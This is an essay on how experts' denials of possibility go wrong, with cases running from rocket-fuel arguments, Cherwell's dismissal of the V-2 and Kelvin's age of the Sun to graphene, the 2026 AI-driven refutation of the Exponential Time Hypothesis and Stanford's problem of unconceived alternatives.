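Bickerton's choice of fuel hardly matters, although Clarke also blames it in the passages from his book that Arsov (2025) reproduces in *Quotes*. Clarke points out that kerosene burned in liquid oxygen gives more energy for its weight than any high explosive. But even hydrogen burned in oxygen, about the best that chemistry offers in practice, releases roughly 3,200 calories a gram, only a fifth of what Bickerton required. Someone who corrected the fuel but still assumed it had to make the whole journey would have agreed with him that nobody could ever reach the Moon.

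Bickerton's phrase for the proposal was "shooting at the moon", and he wrote of a projectile. He seems to have pictured a shell, a single lump that carries all its energy with it to the end. A rocket gets rid of mass as it goes. When a rocket of mass $m$ throws a small mass of gas $dm$ backwards at exhaust speed $u$, its own speed rises by $dv = u\,dm/m$. Adding up these gains from the full mass $m_0$ down to the mass $m_1$ that is left when the fuel runs out gives the rocket equation:

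$$v = u \ln\frac{m_0}{m_1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{m_0}{m_1} = e^{v/u}.$$

A rocket needs a speed of 11.2 km/s to escape Earth. Kerosene and liquid oxygen give an exhaust speed of about 3 km/s, so the rocket must weigh $e^{11.2/3} \approx 42$ times as much full as empty. Hydrogen and oxygen give about 4.4 km/s, which lowers the ratio to $e^{11.2/4.4} \approx 13$. Making the exhaust less than 50% faster cuts the starting weight by more than two-thirds, because the exhaust speed is in the exponent.

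The equation also shows that Clarke's corrected figure was too low. His ten pounds of nitroglycerine for each pound of payload is the minimum set by conservation of energy, but the exhaust carries away much of the energy. Even a perfect engine that turned all of nitroglycerine's heat into motion would need about 23 pounds.

Needing a ratio of 42 rules out the flight only if we assume a single rocket that keeps its empty tanks to the end. If tanks and engines make up a tenth of that rocket's weight, it can never be more than ten times as heavy full as empty, however large it is. But a builder can stack three rockets, each of which falls away when its fuel is gone, so that each has to supply only a third of the speed. With tanks and engines still a tenth of each stage, and the same 3 km/s exhaust, the whole stack needs about 110 tons at take-off for every ton of payload. (This ignores air resistance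 and the fuel spent holding the rocket up while it climbs.) Rockets built in stages like this are expensive, but they took people to the Moon.

Bickerton could have found nearly all of this in print. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had published the equation in 1903, though few people outside Russia knew his work. Robert Goddard's treatise for the Smithsonian Institution, which discussed sending a charge of flash powder to the Moon, was front-page news across the United States in January 1920, as Air & Space's *The Misunderstood Professor* recounts. The following year, Goddard complained in Scientific American about critics who thought a rocket in a vacuum would have nothing to push against. His experiments had shown that a rocket produced more thrust in a vacuum than in air.

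The error spread further than its correction. In August 1935 a New Zealand newspaper column, *Random Notes*, still said that experts knew of no suitable propellant, and gave the figure of 15,000 calories. Even people who had the right numbers could draw the wrong conclusion. Shortly after the war, Time's *Interplanetary Travel* reported a calculation that a 100-ton spaceship would need nearly 8,000 tons of petrol and liquid oxygen, which agrees well with the rocket equation for the engines of the period. The magazine presented atomic energy as the solution, much as Newcomb had wanted a new force, but the rockets that went to the Moon burned kerosene and hydrogen.

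### Campbell's million tons

In 1941, J. W. Campbell estimated that a rocket would have to weigh a million tons at take-off to make a return trip to the Moon, when about one ton would do. His assumption of a gentle acceleration shows how far one input can throw off an estimate, even when the equation is right.

A hovering rocket burns fuel without gaining speed, and a rocket that climbs slowly wastes much of its fuel in the same way. Gravity takes about 9.8 metres per second off a rising rocket's speed every second. Suppose a rocket has to gain 3 km/s going straight up. If it accelerates at three times the strength of gravity, this takes about 100 seconds and gravity removes 1 km/s, so the engine must supply 4 km/s. If it accelerates at half the strength of gravity, the climb takes about 600 seconds and gravity removes 6 km/s, so the engine must supply 9 km/s. With an exhaust speed of 3 km/s,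 the first rocket must weigh 3.8 times as much full as empty, and the second about 20 times as much.

Each additional loss of speed multiplies the required launch weight. At that exhaust speed, an unnecessary 41 km/s spread over the whole journey there and back is enough to make the answer a million times too large. The result is therefore very sensitive to inputs that seem uninteresting, such as the acceleration, which a reader who admires the equation may never question. Campbell had less excuse than Bickerton. Besides Goddard's paper, there was a detailed plan for a manned landing that a dozen members of the British Interplanetary Society worked out between 1937 and 1939. According to Air & Space's *H.M.S. Moon Rocket*, they limited themselves to known physical principles and existing technology.

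### The rocket that Cherwell ruled out

In 1943 the British government had to decide whether Germany was building a rocket that could reach London. Duncan Sandys, the minister in charge of the inquiry, was fairly certain that it was. R. V. Jones, who ran scientific intelligence for the Air Ministry, kept an open mind. Lord Cherwell was convinced that no such rocket was feasible. According to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, he reasoned that a long-range rocket would need enormous thrust at take-off, which only an enormous charge of solid fuel could supply. A rocket large enough to carry that charge would need a conspicuous launcher, either a gun or a ramp. Since nobody had seen one, he concluded that the rocket did not exist.

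The steps follow if the fuel is solid, and others besides Cherwell assumed it was. By June, aerial photographs of Peenemünde, the German research station on the Baltic, showed objects ten or eleven metres long. Both the people who thought these were rockets and the people who did not assumed solid fuel, because that was what British engineers understood. Their own rockets burned cordite, the propellant in ordinary ammunition. The *Thomas Hawksley Lecture* on British rockets explains that an anti-aircraft rocket needs a fast-burning charge to reach its target as quickly as possible. The charge sits inside a metal tube that has to withstand the pressure, so the tube's strength limits how much propellant it can hold.

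The V-2 had a different layout. Perring's *The German V2 Rocket Bomb* describes pumps that drew liquid oxygen from one tank and alcohol mixed with some water from another, and forced them into a separate combustion chamber. Only the chamber had to withstand the full pressure, so the tanks could be light, and about 70 per cent of the rocket's weight was propellant. By the rocket equation, such a rocket reaches 1.20 times its exhaust speed, while one that is 50 per cent propellant reaches only 0.69 times. Range grows roughly with the square of speed, so the lighter construction alone triples the range.

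It also removed the need for a gun or ramp. An unguided rocket that burns out in a moment must leave its launcher fast and pointing the right way. Airplanes and Rockets reports that the V-2's engine delivered 27 tons of thrust for 71 seconds. The rocket weighed about half that, so it rose slowly from a small stand while an automatic pilot kept it straight. The absence of a gun or ramp was therefore good evidence against a giant cordite rocket but almost none against the V-2.

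Meanwhile the evidence that there was a rocket kept growing. On 29 June 1943 Sandys showed the photographs to a meeting in the Cabinet War Room, and Cherwell scornfully suggested that the objects in them were a hoax. Jones recalled replying, in his memoir *Most Secret War*, that a successful hoax would only have drawn British bombers to a genuine and valuable research station. British bombers attacked the station in August. On 26 August Sandys (1943), in *Extracts from the report by Duncan Sandys on German long-range rocket development*, noted that most of the agents and prisoners who mentioned a range put it at over 100 miles. He thought 200 miles "by no means impossible" if the Germans had a new fuel of very high calorific value. He was right about the range, but the rocket burned alcohol rather than a new fuel of that kind.

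Liquid fuel was already a known possibility. Hermann Oberth had published a book on space rockets in 1923, Goddard ran a liquid-fuelled motor the same year and flew one in 1926, and a British team under Isaac Lubbock was testing an engine that burned petrol in liquid oxygen during the war. Cherwell appears not to have studied Goddard's experiments.

Wrongly assuming that the rocket had to be huge also misled people who believed it existed, because a huge rocket could carry a huge warhead. *Lost In Space*, a Royal Air Force journal article, describes how alarmist estimates of the warhead's size gravely concerned the Home Secretary. The real warhead weighed about a ton. On 7 September 1944, Sandys told the public that the Battle of London was over, and discounted the rocket because the Allies were advancing through northern France. The first V-2 hit Chiswick the next evening, fired from the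 Netherlands.

Cherwell's argument would have been stronger if he had based it on cost. The V-1 flying bomb carried nearly as much explosive as the rocket for a fraction of the price, so the rocket was a poor bargain for Germany. But the German army fired some 3,000 of the rockets anyway.

### Four mistakes to look for

The most common mistake in these cases is to rule out one design and conclude that the effect can't be achieved. Gwern, in *Technology Forecasting*, explains why experts are prone to it. A forecaster has to keep looking for any system that would work, and can't stop, as a critic can, after finding one way a system might fail. A simple test is to ask which parts of the argument would change if somebody changed the design. In Bickerton's case, the escape speed is the same for any vehicle, but the premise that the fuel must escape too holds only for a shell.

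Counting designs can also make an outsider too hopeful, since a dozen designs may share one requirement. Newcomb wondered why nobody had pursued a machine lifted by two sets of sails whirling in opposite directions, essentially a helicopter. Such a machine needed a light engine even more than an aeroplane did. Gwern allows for such bottlenecks, where every way of carrying out a necessary step is hard. They are the best argument an expert can offer when no law of nature rules a capability out.

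Experts also assume that a machine must copy nature's method. Newcomb described the bird as a flying machine complete with brain and nerves, and doubted that an engine could ever do the work of muscle, which expands and contracts "in a way that no substance yet discovered" could match. He was probably right about muscle. But a bird's wing both holds the bird up and drives it forward, and Cayley had seen almost a century earlier that a machine could leave these jobs to separate parts. Newcomb had no such trouble with ships, whose builders had never waited for a mechanical fin. He also noted that the largest flyers stop at about the condor, which is a limit for animals that run on muscle and food. Within thirty years of the Wrights' first flight, a German flying boat that weighed 50 tons had carried 169 people at once. *Does the effect itself need the feature that the expert says we cannot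 reproduce, or only the natural example?*

Another mistake is to treat the present value of some quantity as its limit. For the aeroplane the quantity was power per pound, and for the Moon rocket it was the share of the weight that must go into tanks and engines. The questions to ask are *what value would be enough, how far off it is, and how fast the quantity has been changing*. The answers often give an estimate of when something that was called impossible will become possible. It also matters whether the limit belongs to the quantity or to the component that currently supplies it. In Gwern's example, engineers could correctly say that vacuum tubes would soon stop shrinking, but computers went on shrinking because the transistor replaced the tube. Some quantities, such as chemical energy, do have a true ceiling, and Bickerton's figures would have been decisive against a shell that had to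 carry its own charge all the way.

The most harmful mistake in practice is to discount evidence that something works because one knows of no way it could. Kelvin had heard of the trials. When Richard Woolley, later Astronomer Royal, reviewed a book on rockets for *Nature* in 1936, he had a description of German and American experiments in front of him, and he still dismissed space travel as "essentially impracticable". Twenty years later, after an American satellite programme had been announced, he called it "utter bilge". It is reasonable to demand more evidence for something that no known method explains. But Cherwell used his conclusion to explain the photographs away, when he should have treated them as evidence against it. One can catch this mistake by asking the expert beforehand what they would expect to see if they were wrong, and whether they would accept it without an explanation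 of how the thing works. Whoever reports the evidence should be asked the same question, because an inventor who cannot say what would count against his claim is in no better position than Cherwell was.

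## Separating careless denials from well-founded ones

Newcomb, Bickerton and Cherwell could each have found the flaw in their reasoning by reading work others had already published. Other experts have reasoned carefully from the best evidence of their day and still been wrong. To judge how much weight a denial deserves, a listener has to tell these cases apart, preferably before anyone knows whether the denial is correct.

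In 2013, after commenters persuaded him that Fermi's ten per cent estimate might be defensible, Yudkowsky sought similar cases. *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism* describes what he wanted: a false denial, preferably about technology, that would have had the stronger case if people had argued both sides thoroughly using only the knowledge then available. If he had asked only whether a denial was "justifiable", nearly every mistake would have qualified. A comparison is harder to bias, because a judge who relaxes the standard for the denial must also relax it for the opposing case. Yudkowsky also excluded any technology that took more than about seventy years to arrive, since a denial that holds for that long is hardly an error.

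Few cases pass this test. Newcomb's does not, because gliders and Langley's models already made a strong case for the aeroplane. One commenter suggested continental drift, which many geologists rejected because nobody could explain what moved the continents. But its supporters could point to matching fossils and rocks on opposite sides of the Atlantic, so theirs was not clearly the weaker case. A better suggestion was the old argument that the Earth stands still. If the Earth circled the Sun, the nearer stars should appear to shift during the year, but nobody could see this shift. The reasoning was sound, but the stars were much farther away than its proponents assumed, and astronomers did not measure the shift until the 1830s.

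### Kelvin's Sun

Yudkowsky's example was Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Sun. Unlike Kelvin's letter about flying machines, which contained no argument, his work on the Sun contained an excellent one. In an 1862 essay for Macmillan's Magazine, he asked how long the Sun could have been shining. Ordinary burning could not explain its heat, because on modern figures a Sun made of coal and the oxygen to burn it would last only about 1,500 years.

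The best source anyone knew of was gravity. Hermann von Helmholtz had proposed that the Sun formed when scattered matter fell together, and that the energy of the fall became heat. If the result is a uniform ball of mass $M$ and radius $R$, the energy released is

$$E = \frac{3}{5}\,\frac{GM^2}{R},$$

where $G$ is the gravitational constant. With $M = 2.0 \times 10^{30}$ kilograms and $R = 7.0 \times 10^{8}$ metres, this comes to about $2.3 \times 10^{41}$ joules. The Sun radiates $3.8 \times 10^{26}$ joules a second, so the supply lasts $6 \times 10^{14}$ seconds, or about 19 million years. The real Sun is denser at its centre, which might raise the figure to 50 million.

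Kelvin allowed for such uncertainties. He thought the Sun had probably lit the Earth for less than 100 million years, and almost certainly for less than 500 million. He gave other figures at other times (Yudkowsky quotes 60 million and one of his commenters quotes 20 million), but all are far below the Sun's true age of about 4.6 billion years.

Kelvin used his low estimate of the Sun's age as a denial, though a commenter objected that guessing too low a number isn't pessimism. Darwin had estimated in 1859 that the sea took some 300 million years to wear down one district of southern England, and Kelvin replied that the Sun could hardly have been shining for that long. The geologists had real evidence in the great thickness of rock that slow processes had laid down, but it was very imprecise because they had to guess the rates. Darwin soon dropped his figure, and in 1860 the geologist John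 Phillips got only about 96 million years from the thickness of the sediments.

Kelvin also stated the assumption his argument depended on, writing that people could not expect sunlight for many million years more unless there were "sources now unknown to us". He attached this reservation to the Sun's future, but it applies equally to its past. The unknown source was nuclear fusion, in which hydrogen nuclei combine into helium and about 0.7 per cent of their mass becomes energy. If a tenth of the Sun's mass takes part, fusion supplies more than 500 times as much energy as contraction, enough for some ten billion years. Arthur Eddington suggested this source in 1920, and Hans Bethe worked out the reactions in the late 1930s.

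Kelvin's denial passes Yudkowsky's test in 1862, when the other side had only rough rates of erosion and no idea what could keep the Sun hot. By the end of the century, the case for it was much weaker. Henri Becquerel had discovered radioactivity in 1896, and in 1899 the American geologist Thomas Chamberlin argued in reply to Kelvin that atoms might contain enormous energies. But Kelvin had become more confident. In 1897 he put the age of the Earth at between 20 and 40 million years, although nobody had ruled out unknown sources of heat. An expert's denial can therefore be well founded at first and careless when repeated thirty-five years later.

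### Graphene and the flat crystal

Another of Yudkowsky's commenters proposed graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. In the 1930s Rudolf Peierls and Lev Landau argued that a two-dimensional crystal could not exist at any temperature above absolute zero, and David Mermin gave a rigorous version of the argument in 1968. Heat makes the atoms of a crystal vibrate, and long, gentle waves cost very little energy. In a three-dimensional crystal the combined effect of all these waves stays small. In a flat one, the mean square distance $\langle u^2 \rangle$ of an atom from its proper place grows with the width $L$ of the sheet:

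$$\langle u^2 \rangle \propto T \ln\frac{L}{a},$$

where $T$ is the temperature and $a$ the spacing between atoms. The logarithm has no upper limit, so in an infinite sheet the atoms drift arbitrarily far from their places and the regular pattern disappears.

But a logarithm grows very slowly. A sheet one centimetre wide is ten thousand times as wide as one that measures a thousandth of a millimetre, and its $\langle u^2 \rangle$ is only about twice as large. With graphene's measured stiffness, atoms in the centimetre-wide sheet at room temperature typically stray sideways by about a hundredth of a nanometre, while their neighbours are 0.14 nanometres away. The sheet would have to be far wider than the observable universe for its atoms to stray by even a fifth of that distance.

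In 2004 Andre Geim and Konstantin Novoselov isolated graphene in Manchester by peeling flakes from graphite with adhesive tape and laying them on silicon. The flakes were finite and had a support to keep them flat, so they met neither condition of the theorem. One commenter still defended Landau because a free sheet of graphene readily rolls up. Rolling up is a real problem, but it is different from the loss of order that the theorem describes. The same commenter criticized people who concluded that graphene would be useless for forgetting that it can be put on a backing or stretched over a frame.

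Graphene passes Yudkowsky's test less clearly than Kelvin's Sun does. The mathematics was right, but physicists who thought it ruled out a laboratory flake could have checked the size of the effect with one line of arithmetic. Surface chemists had also been growing single layers of graphite on metals since the 1960s. When an expert cites a theorem, a listener who can't follow the proof can still ask what the theorem assumes and whether those assumptions hold in the case being discussed. Here the theorem assumed an infinite sheet, so it didn't rule out a small flake.

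### What the Exponential Time Hypothesis ruled out

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 is the best recent case of a well-founded denial proving wrong, because specialists had stated the denial precisely and spent decades trying to break it. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow sets out the definitions in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that, for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT, where each condition involves at most three of the $n$ variables, needs $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case.

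The constant may be small, and people did know how to beat exhaustive search. Lecture slides by the computer scientist Ryan Williams, *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, give a method that takes about $2^{n - n/k}$ steps when each condition involves $k$ variables. With 90 variables and $k = 3$, it takes about $2^{60}$ steps, compared with $2^{90}$ for exhaustive search. The saving shrinks as $k$ grows, and with $k = 100$ the exponent is only one per cent smaller than for exhaustive search. The strong form of the hypothesis was that no algorithm can avoid this, so that for any saving $\varepsilon > 0$, however small, there is some $k$ for which no algorithm solves every problem in $2^{(1-\varepsilon)n}$ steps.

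Researchers relied on these statements because hardly anyone can prove that a problem is hard. They could prove instead that a fast method for some other problem would also give a fast method for satisfiability. For example, the standard way to count the edits that turn one text or DNA sequence into another takes about $n^2$ steps for sequences of length $n$, and Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk proved that a substantially faster method would refute the strong hypothesis. People who trusted the hypothesis had good reason to stop looking for one. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of such results that rested on the ordinary hypothesis in the hundreds, if not thousands.

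The main evidence for the exponential time hypothesis was that researchers had failed to find much faster algorithms. Beame (2024), in *ETH, SETH and Fine-Grained Complexity, Lifting*, told his students that after more than fifty years of effort the best algorithms barely improved on brute force, and that it seemed reasonable to conjecture that the problem really is that hard. The strong form of the hypothesis had an extra weakness because it concerns an endless series of problems, each of which already has an algorithm faster than exhaustive search. *More Consequences of Falsifying SETH and the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture* (2018) calls this unfortunate for anyone who wants to be confident in the strong form.

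### What odds specialists gave

*Computational Math with Neural Networks is Hard* (2025) still describes both hypotheses as widely believed, especially the ordinary one. But some specialists had doubts. More than ten years before the refutation, Williams wrote in his slides, "I believe SETH is false" (SETH is the strong form). He called this a minority opinion and joked that he had no chance of being proved wrong in his lifetime, since that would require proving the hypothesis.

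Williams later published estimated likelihoods for the field's major open problems. He gave a 20 per cent chance that P equals NP, which would mean that computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Fortnow discussed this figure in Computational Complexity's *NP is Hard* (2018). If P equals NP, then 3-SAT has a fast algorithm and the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false, so anyone who gives P equals NP a 20 per cent chance must give at least the same chance to the hypothesis being false.

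Fortnow thought this figure was nearly 20 points too high. He complained that people who argue from past surprises pick out a few results and ignore the great majority of theorems that went as expected, like someone who expects to win the lottery because other people have won it. He was more careful about the strong hypothesis. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), he wrote that nobody could be completely confident in it or in a few similar assumptions, but that computer scientists would probably not disprove them in the near future. That forecast held for ten years, until a disproof that AI systems had mostly produced.

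### The refutation

Anthropic dates its model's discovery to 16 October 2026. The model worked without human input and produced 14 million tokens, or fragments of words, on the way, about as much text as a hundred novels. OpenAI's model had independently found a method that solves 3-SAT in

$$2^{\,O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

steps, where the $O$ hides a constant factor. What matters is the fraction $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$ that multiplies $n$. It is about 0.71 for a million variables and 0.36 for $10^{100}$, and it goes on falling towards zero. Whatever constant $c$ the hypothesis proposes, the exponent eventually drops below $cn$.

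*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one method in OpenAI's paper by comparing the variables to on/off switches and the conditions to rules. The algorithm counts the settings that obey every rule, which also settles whether there are any. If 100 switches fell into two teams of 50 and no rule mentioned both teams, one could count the valid settings for each team and multiply the two counts, trying $2 \times 2^{50}$ settings instead of $2^{100}$. Hard problems don't split like this, so the algorithm builds a family of altered problems, one for each value of a number $T$. The problem at $T = 0$ is the original. At certain other values, the problem almost splits into small teams, which makes the count much easier to compute. Because the count is a polynomial in $T$, a few facts about it at the easy values are enough to recover the answer at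 $T = 0$.

Their smallest example has three switches and two rules, "1 or 2" and "2 or 3". Five of the eight settings obey both. If switch 2 in the second rule is replaced by a blend, $(1-T)$ times switch 2 plus $T$ times switch 3, the count becomes $5 - 2T$. At $T = 1$ the second rule involves only switch 3, so the problem splits and the count is $3 \times 1 = 3$. From that value and the slope of $-2$, one can work back to the original count of 5. The full algorithm has to do this for problems that never split cleanly, and most of the proof deals with limiting the computation that the leftover links require.

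The refutation required no new mathematical principle comparable to fusion, which Kelvin lacked. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports an even simpler one a month later. In hindsight, a human researcher could have found the idea at any time. But before October 2026, someone arguing for a fast algorithm could have offered little more than a hunch, so the hypothesis passes Yudkowsky's test.

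Much of the field survived the refutation. Fortnow notes that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Brunner and colleagues went back to a weaker hypothesis from 1990, which rules out only running times of $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ for a fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. The new algorithms don't come close to that speed. Many of the old results still hold under the weaker hypothesis in very slightly weaker form, so researchers had assumed more than they needed.

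Some people hope that a version of the algorithm will help with satisfiability problems in practice. Fortnow replied in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that it will never beat the standard method that working solvers use. The thresholds Szeider calculated support this claim for OpenAI's present algorithm. But "never" also covers future versions, and Fortnow gives no argument about those.

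Two other unproved limits on algorithms were broken the same autumn. One was that no algorithm can find three numbers adding up to zero in a list of $n$ numbers in substantially fewer than $n^2$ steps (3SUM). The other was that no algorithm can find the shortest routes between all pairs of $n$ points in a network in substantially fewer than $n^3$ steps (APSP). Gasarch treats both, along with the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as broken by the recent results from OpenAI and Anthropic (*3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!*, Computational Complexity, 2026).

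### How to tell them apart

A careful expert states the premises and lets other people attack them. Kelvin published his, so Thomas Huxley could remind geologists that mathematics, like a mill, grinds only what people put into it. Impagliazzo and Paturi stated theirs as a formula, and Williams spent years attacking the strong version of their hypothesis. His slides mark one attempt after another as "FAILED!", though one of the failures led him to solve a notorious open problem about circuits. Newcomb, by contrast, never tested his premise that flight needed some new agency.

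An outsider can often judge more easily how an expert treats contrary evidence. Newcomb had abundant evidence against his view, and he explained it away or overlooked it. The evidence against Kelvin's view was real but vague, and for a while it was reasonable for him to prefer a calculation. Before October 2026 there was almost no evidence against the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

It also matters whether somebody has proved the limit or only failed to break it. The graphene theorem is proved, so we only need to check whether it applies. Nobody had proved the computational limits, but some unproved limits have much better support than others. About two years before the refutations, Gasarch drafted a list of his reasons for believing several of the computational limits, which he published afterwards on Computational Complexity. For 3SUM, his reasons were that many people had tried to break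 the limit, which he said was not mathematical evidence, and his own opinion. The limits for only about 15 to 20 other problems depended on it.

The belief that P does not equal NP has far more evidence behind it. Aaronson, in *The Scientific Case for P≠NP*, describes tens of thousands of problems known to be easy and tens of thousands of hard ones, all equivalent to each other. A single problem found in both groups would prove that P equals NP, and in half a century nobody has found one. Barak (2012), in *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity*, agreed with Aaronson that in another science people would by now have declared it a law of nature. The comparison is fair, because nobody has proved the conservation of energy mathematically either. We trust it because it could have failed in so many places and has not. P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when Computational Complexity's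 *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) advised readers not to expect AI to settle it soon.

Even so, an outsider could not have told from specialists' beliefs which assumptions would hold. Fortnow's 2016 list of assumptions included both the strong hypothesis and the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many problems even a good approximate answer is hard to find. According to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), OpenAI's AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026 and refuted the strong hypothesis within three weeks.

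The weight of an unbroken record of failure also depends on who has been trying. In *A Fine-Grained Approach to Algorithms and Complexity*, Vassilevska Williams described important problems where the known techniques get stuck and decades had brought no improvement. She was right, but that record reflected what human researchers could find with the time and patience they had. Once a model could write 14 million tokens on a single problem, fifty years of human failure was weaker evidence that no algorithm existed. Similarly, when an expert says that AI cannot do something because every attempt so far has failed, the strength of that evidence depends on which systems made the attempts and how long ago.

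## Allowing for methods nobody has thought of

An expert who has seen every known method fail can't conclude that nothing will work unless there are no other methods worth trying. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), Kyle Stanford found the same gap in arguments for scientific theories. He argued that scientists often accept a theory because they have ruled out the rivals they could think of, but that they have repeatedly failed to think of serious rivals and probably still do. He calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives. Critics have disputed nearly every step of his argument, and some of their objections help us decide when to be equally suspicious of an expert's denial.

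### Reasoning by elimination

In eliminative inference, a reasoner lists the possible explanations, uses evidence to rule out all but one, and accepts the one that is left. *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation* (Magnus 2009) gives the example of a murder in a secluded manor. If one of five suspects must be the killer and the evidence clears four, the fifth did it. This reasoning is good as long as nobody else was in the house, which a detective can check by examining the doors. A scientist who wants to know what matter is made of has no comparable way to check that the list of explanations is complete.

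Rowbottom, in *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives*, uses probability theory to show how much depends on the list. Let $h$ be the favoured theory, $e$ the evidence, $h_1, h_2, \dots$ the known rivals, and $c$ the possibility that the truth is something nobody has thought of. Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(h)\,P(e \mid h)}{P(h)\,P(e \mid h) + \sum_i P(h_i)\,P(e \mid h_i) + P(c)\,P(e \mid c)}.$$

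Suppose that scientists give three theories a 30 per cent chance each and reserve 10 per cent for $c$. An experiment then refutes two of the theories and gives a result that the third made 90 per cent likely. If unknown explanations made that result only 10 per cent likely, the probability of the third theory rises to 96 per cent. If they made it 90 per cent likely, the probability rises only to 75 per cent. If the scientists should also have reserved 40 per cent for $c$, leaving 20 per cent for each theory, the probability rises only to 33 per cent.

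The experiment is the same in all three cases, which differ only in figures that nobody can look up. Rowbottom quotes the philosopher Wesley Salmon, who thought it hopeless to ask how probable the evidence is given theories that nobody has yet conceived, because we would have to predict the future history of science to answer.

### What Darwin, Galton and Weismann missed

Stanford's main evidence comes from nineteenth-century theories of heredity. He chose biology because he expected rival theories that scientists had missed to be harder to find there than in theoretical physics. He also wanted a period recent enough that its biologists shared basic assumptions with today's, such as rejecting vitalism, the idea that living things depend on a special life force.

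In 1868 Charles Darwin proposed that every part of the body gives off particles, called gemmules, which gather in the eggs and sperm and carry that part's properties to the next generation. On this theory the parent's nose helps to cause the child's nose. Both noses could instead have a common cause, some hereditary material that passes down the generations and builds each body. According to Stanford, Darwin did not think of this idea, though it would have explained the same facts, and there is no sign that he considered and rejected it. Francis Galton proposed a theory of this kind in 1875, and Stanford reports that it perplexed Darwin and his colleagues.

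*Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (Ruhmkorff, 2011) summarises possibilities that Galton also overlooked. He assumed that each unit of hereditary information expresses itself automatically, and missed the possibility that its effect might depend on the other units present. He also assumed that the hereditary material turns into the organs, and missed the possibility that it might only direct how the body builds them. The German biologist August Weismann did not conceive of any process that would leave a full copy of the hereditary information in specialised cells. Biologists now know that nearly every cell in the body has such a copy, and that liver and skin cells differ because they use different genes.

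Darwin could have thought of a common cause with the evidence he had. *Conceiving the Inconceivable* (Buonocore, Margoni and Pero, 2023) distinguishes such cases from those in which the limits of a period's data, methods and theories prevent people from conceiving an alternative. Kelvin's failure to think of fusion as the Sun's source of energy is of the second kind. In 1862 nobody knew that atoms had nuclei, let alone that nuclei could fuse, so more hours of thought would not have given him the idea.

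Stanford infers from these three men, and from a longer list of briefer cases, that today's scientists are also missing serious rivals to their theories. A serious rival, in his sense, is one that the available evidence supports at least as well, which excludes fantasies such as an evil demon that deceives everybody. He concludes that we should use our most fundamental theories to predict and build things without literally believing them.

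### What survives when a theory falls

Stanford argues against scientific realism, roughly the view that our best theories are at least approximately true. Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don’t know can’t hurt you*, defends realism while granting nearly everything Stanford says about history. He agrees that scientists miss alternatives that their successors will accept, but argues that parts of the old theories survive and that a realist need only believe those parts.

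Stanford had called this a Pyrrhic victory, because we identify the sound parts of a discarded theory by comparing it with the theory that replaced it. To defend present science, a realist must say in advance which parts will last. Chakravartty replies that we can do this by asking whether we know a thing's causes and effects well enough to manipulate it systematically. J. J. Thomson, Robert Millikan, Ernest Rutherford and Niels Bohr held very different theories of the electron, but they all believed it had a negative charge and used that charge in experiments.

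This defends much of science, but it defends denials much less well. When a new theory replaces an old one, the old one can still be approximately true. But the discovery of a new method can prove an expert's denial wrong even when what she knows about the existing methods is still true. Clarke's imaginary physicist of 1890 knew a great deal about burning coal, coiled springs and flywheels, and all of it is still true. His denial failed because he had also claimed that nothing else could release so much energy.

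Chakravartty also calls Stanford's argument a "novel red herring". According to an older argument, the pessimistic induction, our successful theories are probably false, since many earlier successful theories proved false. He thinks any answer to this older argument will also answer Stanford's.

Magnus disagrees, because the older argument generalises about theories, whereas Stanford's generalises about scientists. If a realist lists many discoveries that nobody has overturned, that weakens the claim that theories usually fail, but it does not show that the discoverers had considered every serious rival. Another realist reply is that science works like natural selection, so the surviving theories are the fit ones. But scientists can choose only among theories that somebody has imagined, just as natural selection can act only on variants that arise.

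Magnus also narrows Stanford's argument, saying it threatens a theory only if scientists reached the theory by elimination and have no good reason to think their list of alternatives was complete. Astronomers, for example, can conclude without elimination that the gravity of distant stars bends light, because they have measured the bending near the Sun during eclipses and the Sun is a typical star. Stanford sometimes writes as though his argument covered nearly all fundamental science, which Magnus thinks goes too far.

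We can sort experts' denials the same way, by whether they rest on a proof that covers every method or on a list of known methods. The proof that a one-time pad is secure covers every program, so a denial based on it holds even if the expert has overlooked some methods of attack. But if a security engineer says that an AI system cannot break into a network because he has closed the four routes he knows of, his denial depends on there being no other routes.

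### Whether whole communities miss things

Darwin, Galton and Weismann were three people working within about 25 years, when biology was a small field. Two other philosophers, Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith, objected that such cases tell us little about science as a whole. Galton supplied the idea that Darwin had missed within seven years, and later biologists supplied the ones that Galton and Weismann had missed. A large community can also be reliable when its members are not. If each scientist has only a 5 per cent chance of thinking of a particular rival, the chance that at least one of a hundred will think of it is

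$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 99.4 \text{ per cent}.$$

This calculation assumes that the hundred scientists think independently. Magnus, following the historian Thomas Kuhn, argues that scientists make progress by sharing a framework and not questioning all of it at once, so many of them will leave the same assumption unquestioned. For about 27 years, the many computer scientists who worked on 3-SAT all missed the idea that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This one case shows that a large community can miss an idea, though not how often that happens.

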